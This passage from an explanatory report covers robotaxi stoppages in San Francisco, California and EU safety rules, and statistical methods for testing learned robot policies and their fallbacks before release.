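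The companies can also point to the danger of driving into floodwater. Earlier in 2026, a software fault allowed Waymo cars in San Antonio to drive into deeply flooded streets. On the morning of the November flooding, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars elsewhere in the city. Waymo's passengers on Oak Street were safer stopped in front of the water than in it. The objection is to where the car stopped, because it left other drivers with no good route.

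City officials have complained about such stops for years. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transport authority described 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked lanes for minutes to hours. The stops were concentrated downtown, at junctions and on streets with buses, bicycle routes or many serious crashes. The authority believed most stops went unreported because they happened late at night. That August, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The company then agreed to halve its fleet.

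In a letter after 4 July 2026, Lurie described Waymo cars that "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. He asked for more information from the company and for proof, before deployment, that its cars can cope with such events. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, also blamed Waymo for the gridlock. The heavy crowds and the closure of the Golden Gate Bridge would have caused congestion anyway, and no published account measures how much the robotaxis added.

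A stationary robotaxi takes up emergency services' staff time as well as road space. A dispatcher on hold with Waymo cannot take another call. Smith argues that first responders in effect subsidise the technology by spending public time on a private company's stranded cars.

### What California and federal regulators require

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, four months after the power cut. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on stopped cars:

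- Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what the car is doing.
- Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically. The company must order its fleet out within two minutes of the message.
- Companies must report when cars become immobilised, including how long each was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at the same time.
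- The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather without suspending the company's permit.

The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute hold in December, but it doesn't shorten the cars' queue for remote help. The two-minute limit applies to the company's order, which a car boxed in by traffic can't carry out. Companies must also use a redundant communications network and describe what a car does if its link fails. This matters for events like 4 July, though a crowd can overload two phone networks at once.

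The reporting rule counts a car as immobilised only if it can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The rule apparently misses a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, gets an answer from a remote assistant and drives on. Many of the 1,593 long stops in December may have been of this kind, because the Assembly's paper reports that the cars ultimately completed their trips, even though it uses the power cut as an example of immobilisation.

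Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the start date for this power as 1 July 2026, while the Assembly's paper gives 1 January. The company has 72 hours to respond, but the rules specify no fine or other penalty for the violation itself.

The DMV has already used its power to impose partial restrictions, barring Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November 2026 and citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. In these cases the cars kept going when they should have stopped. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents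 caused no injuries or collisions, and it limited its freeway driving in other states while it reviewed its performance.

Federal oversight focuses on crashes and safety defects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, and it opened an investigation of Cruise after two such reports involved pedestrians. NHTSA's recall system then recorded the faulty pullover and the software change. But companies don't have to file a crash report when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance without being involved in a crash.

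## Testing the loop and its fallback before release

In 2025, a team at Toyota Research Institute compared learned robot policies in 1,800 trials on physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Many of the differences they found between policies would not have been detectable in a test of the usual size. A company about to release a robot has a harder task, because it must show that serious failures are rare and that the fallback works when one occurs.

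### Blind trials on physical robots

The team asked whether it helps to train one large policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations before fine-tuning it on a single task. It describes the test in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The robots had two arms, and the eight physical tasks ranged from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple. Each starting arrangement went through the same steps:

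1. A screen overlays a picture of the desired scene on the camera's view, and an evaluator moves the objects until the two match.
2. The robot attempts the task once with each policy, in random order. The evaluator restores the scene between attempts and does not know which policy is running.
3. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.

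The team used 50 arrangements per task and condition. The random order keeps a change in the light from favouring one policy, and the blinding keeps evaluators from being kinder to the policy they expect to win. Other staff re-scored about 27 per cent of the trials and disagreed about success in 2.3 per cent of those. Scoring errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 50 and 70 per cent, but they are far too large to test a claim that a robot fails once in 10,000 attempts.

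The fine-tuned large policy did better overall than the single-task policy. In simulation, with 200 trials per task, it was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks in ordinary scenes and on 10 of 16 when the lighting, textures or camera positions changed. Testing only in ordinary scenes would have missed most of that advantage. The team warns that the results in many robotics papers may be noise.

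Ten trials can be too few to show which of two policies is better. If one policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, the worse policy matches or beats the better one in 24 per cent of comparisons with ten trials each. With 50 trials each, this falls to about 2 per cent.

### When to stop a comparison

If a team finds no clear difference after 50 trials, running 20 more and testing again raises the chance of a false positive, and each further test raises it more. If two policies are equally good and a team applies a 5 per cent test to the accumulated results after each of five equal batches, it has about a 14 per cent chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

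*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test developed at the institute and Princeton University that lets evaluators check the results after every pair of trials.

1. The team chooses the largest number of trials it is willing to run and an acceptable chance of a false finding, such as 500 trials per policy and 5 per cent.
2. The program spreads that chance evenly over the trials, so each one may add 0.01 percentage points.
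3. It calculates in advance which pairs of success counts are so lopsided that equally good policies would rarely produce them.
4. After each pair of trials, the evaluator looks up the current counts and either stops with a decision or continues. If the trials run out first, the result is undecided.

On physical robots, the number of trials needed depended heavily on the size of the difference:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy before a decision |
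|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after shorter and longer training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with extra objects more often and less often | 59% and 68% | Undecided after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different policies | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

The ranges come from different choices of the maximum. Snyder and colleagues calculate that a confident decision in the carrot tests would take about 500 trials per policy if the true rates matched the measured ones. An undecided result is therefore not evidence that two policies are equally good.

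The team also has to fix the robot's settings before the test, because a robot on sale runs with one setting and only the result for that setting counts. Bansal and colleagues selected their headline figure for PushT. For Cube, they quoted the better result from two replanning settings, 92 per cent, when frequent replanning gave 82 per cent.

### What a run without failures shows

Even a clear winner may not be good enough for release, since a policy that succeeds 92 per cent of the time fails once in about 12 attempts. The question before release is how high the failure rate could still be after a test without failures. If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent:

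p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 therefore takes almost 30,000 trials without a failure. At three minutes each, including the time to reset the scene, that is 62 days of continuous testing. If the robot fails once, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,400.

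The formula assumes that every trial draws its starting state independently from the conditions the robot will meet in use. The towel test repeated each of five starting arrangements ten times. If a policy always failed from 5 per cent of possible arrangements, a test with five random arrangements would miss the problem 77 per cent of the time, however often the robot repeated them, while a test with fifty would miss it 8 per cent of the time.

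Trials also cover only the conditions tested. In the spill test above, the same policy's score fell from 80 to 28 per cent when the evaluators replaced a white towel and a short blue mug with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. A policy can also fail in ordinary conditions in a way that it does not in altered ones. When the Toyota team simulated turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 ordinary trials, but this did not happen when the scene's appearance changed.

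Suppose a warehouse robot completes 300 trials on dry floors without a failure, but 10 per cent of its work will be on wet floors. The trials put an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate on dry floors and give no bound for wet ones. If it fell every time on a wet floor, it would fail in about 10 per cent of its tasks.

### How far to trust simulated runs

A simulator can produce 30,000 runs, but they measure only how often the simulated robot fails. The Toyota team tested three tasks both in simulation and on physical robots. On two of them, every policy did better on the physical robots, although the team had expected simulation to be easier.

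A time limit was a likely cause of the gap between simulated and physical results on the mug task. The simulator ended each run after a fixed time, while human evaluators let the robot finish. When the team applied the same limit to the physical runs, the success rate was similarly low. The team had not yet explained the gap on the other task, putting a kiwi in the centre of a table.

The comparison in simulation was also misleading. Before fine-tuning, the large policy did about as well as the single-task policies across the simulated tasks, but clearly worse across the physical tasks in ordinary conditions. Part of this difference may come from the choice of tasks, since there were 16 simulated tasks and only three physical ones. The fine-tuned policy's advantage appeared in both sets.

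Matching success rates would not be enough either. Suppose engineers run 50 starting states in both settings:

| | Success in reality | Failure in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 35 | 8 |
| Failure in simulation | 4 | 3 |

The success rates in simulation (86 per cent) and in reality (78 per cent) are fairly close, but the simulator predicted only 3 of the 11 real failures. A team that used it to search for dangerous states would miss most of them.

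A learned video model can replace a hand-built simulator by generating the camera images that would follow each action. It is quicker to set up for a new scene, but it can also show failed actions as successful, as LeWM did with missed grasps of a cube. If a robot is tested inside the same model it plans with, the test contains every error the planner relies on, so a plan that exploits those errors passes. Engineers need a separate model for testing, trained on different recordings, and must compare its results with physical runs from the same starting states.

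### From recordings to a first site

Neither simulation nor a few hundred physical trials is enough alone, so engineers can test in stages, each adding something real that the previous one lacked. They should inject faults at every stage.

| Stage | Faults to inject | Quantities to log | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Blank, frozen and delayed images; positions scaled by a wrong factor | Prediction error at each step ahead; size of planned actions; delay from fault to alarm | The monitor catches every injected fault in time, with few false alarms on clean recordings |
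| Simulation | Wrong gain; unfamiliar starting states; lost grip or ground contact | Predicted and true cost at every iteration; smallest distance to each limit; end state of each fallback | More iterations do not raise the true cost, and every fallback ends in an approved state |
| Real controller with a simulated robot | Late and missing messages; a planner that hangs; a lost network link | Age of the measurement behind each command; longest cycle; time from fault to first fallback command | No late command reaches the motors, and the fallback always starts in time |
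| Slow supervised motion | Covered camera; slippery floor; object pulled from the gripper; power cut | Stopping distance; final posture; gap between predicted and measured states | Every stop stays within the planned margin, and again at each higher speed |
| Limited deployment | Scheduled loss of the network, of remote help and of permission to continue | Fallbacks per hour and per task, with causes; waiting time for help | A period fixed in advance passes with no serious failure and no unexplained fallback |

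Recordings can expose faults in the data. On the Wall task, comparing the agent's movement in the images with its stored positions would have revealed the factor-of-two error before anyone planned with the model. But a recording contains only the results of actions already taken, so it can't show where a new plan would take the agent.

In simulation, engineers can execute the plan after every iteration, as Tian and colleagues did on Wall. They can also change the gain, the ratio of actual to predicted movement. The earlier gripper loop diverges at a gain of 2.5, so engineers can use that value to test whether the robot detects divergence. A check that triggers after the error increases twice in a row stops the gripper at 22.5 mm of error, while one that waits for four increases lets the error reach 51 mm.

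Tests on the real controller include its real delays. NVIDIA describes Halos, a safety system for warehouse robots that discards camera events with old timestamps and falls back to a safe state if a camera is blocked or its images look unfamiliar. Engineers can test it by feeding artificial camera images to the real hardware. They should include a case where the camera freezes and its software keeps sending the last image stamped with the current time, because a check on timestamps alone would accept those copies.

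A loop that runs ten times a second can complete an hour-long test without missing a deadline and still have an average rate of up to about three missed deadlines an hour. The test covers 36,000 cycles, and if none is late, the upper limit on the rate of late cycles is about one in 12,000. Late cycles tend to cluster when the computer is busy, so engineers should run this test at full load.

Running the robot slowly makes faults in the first physical tests less dangerous, because at a tenth of the speed it has a hundredth of the kinetic energy. Slow tests also hide problems. The wheeled robot from the braking example needs 0.45 m to stop from 1 m/s but only 0.05 m from 0.2 m/s, so a perfect record at low speed is weak evidence of safety at full speed. A walking robot may even need a different way of balancing when it walks slowly.

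Limited deployment should include tests of faults that affect many robots at once. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts, but a drill in which every car sends a request within the same ten minutes might have revealed the backlog before December 2025. Engineers can run such a drill with parked cars and simulated requests.

After a change to the model, a threshold or the number of refinement passes, the robot returns to an earlier stage of testing. The Toyota team discovered after its evaluation that a software error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the physical trials was too expensive, so the team ran a smaller comparison in simulation, where the corrected policy did better in changed scenes. A simulated comparison is reasonable for research, but a company selling a robot would need to test the corrected version physically.

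### Triggering the fallback on purpose

Ordinary trials rarely test the fallback. If the robot needs it in one task in 1,000, a test of 300 tasks has only a 26 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. Engineers therefore have to trigger it deliberately, from many different states.

Forced triggers also make it practical to test the claim of one harmful failure in 10,000 tasks. Harm occurs only if the learned loop fails and the fallback then fails to make the robot safe. If 300 ordinary tasks pass without a loop failure, the upper limit on the loop's failure rate is 1 per cent. If 300 forced fallbacks all succeed, the upper limit on the fallback's failure rate is also 1 per cent. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 trials instead of 30,000. The combined confidence is 90 per cent rather than 95, because either limit can be wrong.

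The multiplication is valid only if the forced failures resemble the real ones. In the Cruise crash, losing track of the pedestrian contributed to both the emergency and the wrong response. Engineers should inject the original fault, such as a blocked sensor, and let the robot detect it, because pressing the stop button tests only the stop.

The number of states grows quickly. Three speeds, two loads, four phases of a task and two kinds of floor make 48 combinations, and seven triggers in each give 336 trials. If all succeed, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.9 per cent, but for any single combination it is still 35 per cent. A team can add trials where it expects failures, such as a full load at full speed on a dusty floor. It should count these separately, because deliberately difficult trials don't estimate the average failure rate.

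The test should continue after the robot stops. The Cruise car had already stopped once when it began to drag the pedestrian. Engineers should also add a second fault during the fallback, for example by cutting the network while the robot is backing away, and check that the robot does not resume work without the required permission.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machinery in the European Union must comply with Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a directive from 2006. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex sets special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Such a system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on its safety software's decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. People must be able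 to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Other rules apply to every machine. Each of these suggests a test with injected faults:

| Requirement | A test that would supply evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing can prevent a stop once someone has ordered it | Order a stop while the planner hangs and the computer is at full load |
| No part of the machine, or object it holds, falls if power or communication fails | Cut each during a lift with the heaviest load |
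| Learning cannot change settings in a way that creates a hazard | Feed the learning phase bad data and check the safety limits |
| Protective devices stay fully effective or order a stop | Disconnect or cover each sensor while the robot moves |

The Regulation also requires manufacturers to ensure that users can test safety functions, where applicable. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which matters for a humanoid that falls when it loses power. These rules do not set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate, so the manufacturer has to justify its own.

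It is less clear which robots the special rules cover. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour. A network that keeps learning in use seems to qualify, but one whose weights stay fixed after training may or may not. Most of the learned models in robots on sale could be of this fixed kind.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess before sale. They include safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers that follow the relevant European standards can assess a conventional person detector themselves.

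Under a July 2026 law, most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show conformity (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, on EUR-Lex). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no such machinery standards were available in August, though the basic safety requirements apply without them.

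Few robots may be affected at first. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, includes the British government's view that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not meet that threshold. A manufacturer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep learned software out of the safety functions.

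### Can a learned component be a safety component?

Engineers disagree about whether to accept that separation as a rule. One approach uses a learned planner for the task and a conventional safety system to stop it, as in the Simplex architecture or the fixed shield of Zhong and colleagues. Its supporters can point out that engineers can rate a conventional safety circuit from its design, as with Digit's safety controller, while a network can fail on an unfamiliar image even when no component is faulty. Testing alone cannot show that a network is as reliable, because such low failure rates take too long to confirm.

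The argument for learned safety functions is that conventional sensors often cannot tell hazards from harmless objects. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for these systems, gives the example of a driverless forklift loading a trailer. Its onboard sensors wrongly register cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. In NVIDIA's design, learned software monitors the loading area through external cameras. If it detects no workers there while the forklift is inside the trailer, a simple program on a separate safety processor switches off the onboard protection. The program switches the protection back on when a worker enters or the cameras become unreliable.

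The simple program is conventional, but it acts on the learned software's output. If that software misses a worker and no other check detects the error, the program will work as designed and leave the protection off. The testing body TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, but NVIDIA's account does not include the rate at which the software misses people.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives engineers terms for this dispute. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function, AI that controls a machine protected by a conventional safety function, and AI used to design safety functions. It also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it as they stand, only with additional methods, or not at all. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is planned as a technical specification, which can contain requirements.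 NVIDIA, which leads the group writing it, describes it as upcoming. Agility is already having Digit's AI components inspected against TR 5469 at NVIDIA's own laboratory, before another organisation decides on final certification.

EU law permits learned safety components, but an independent assessor must evaluate the self-evolving ones, and there is no machinery standard for AI to apply yet. For a planner, a conventional safety system is easier to justify because it can stop the robot without interpreting the plan. Detecting people may require learned software, in which case a second sensor can greatly reduce missed detections. If the learned detector misses one person in 10,000 and an independent scanner misses one in 1,000, both miss the same person once in 10 million encounters. That advantage is lost if steam blinds both sensors at once or if the design switches the scanner off. Engineers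 should therefore measure the forklift's missed detections with its onboard protection disabled, using dummies instead of people.
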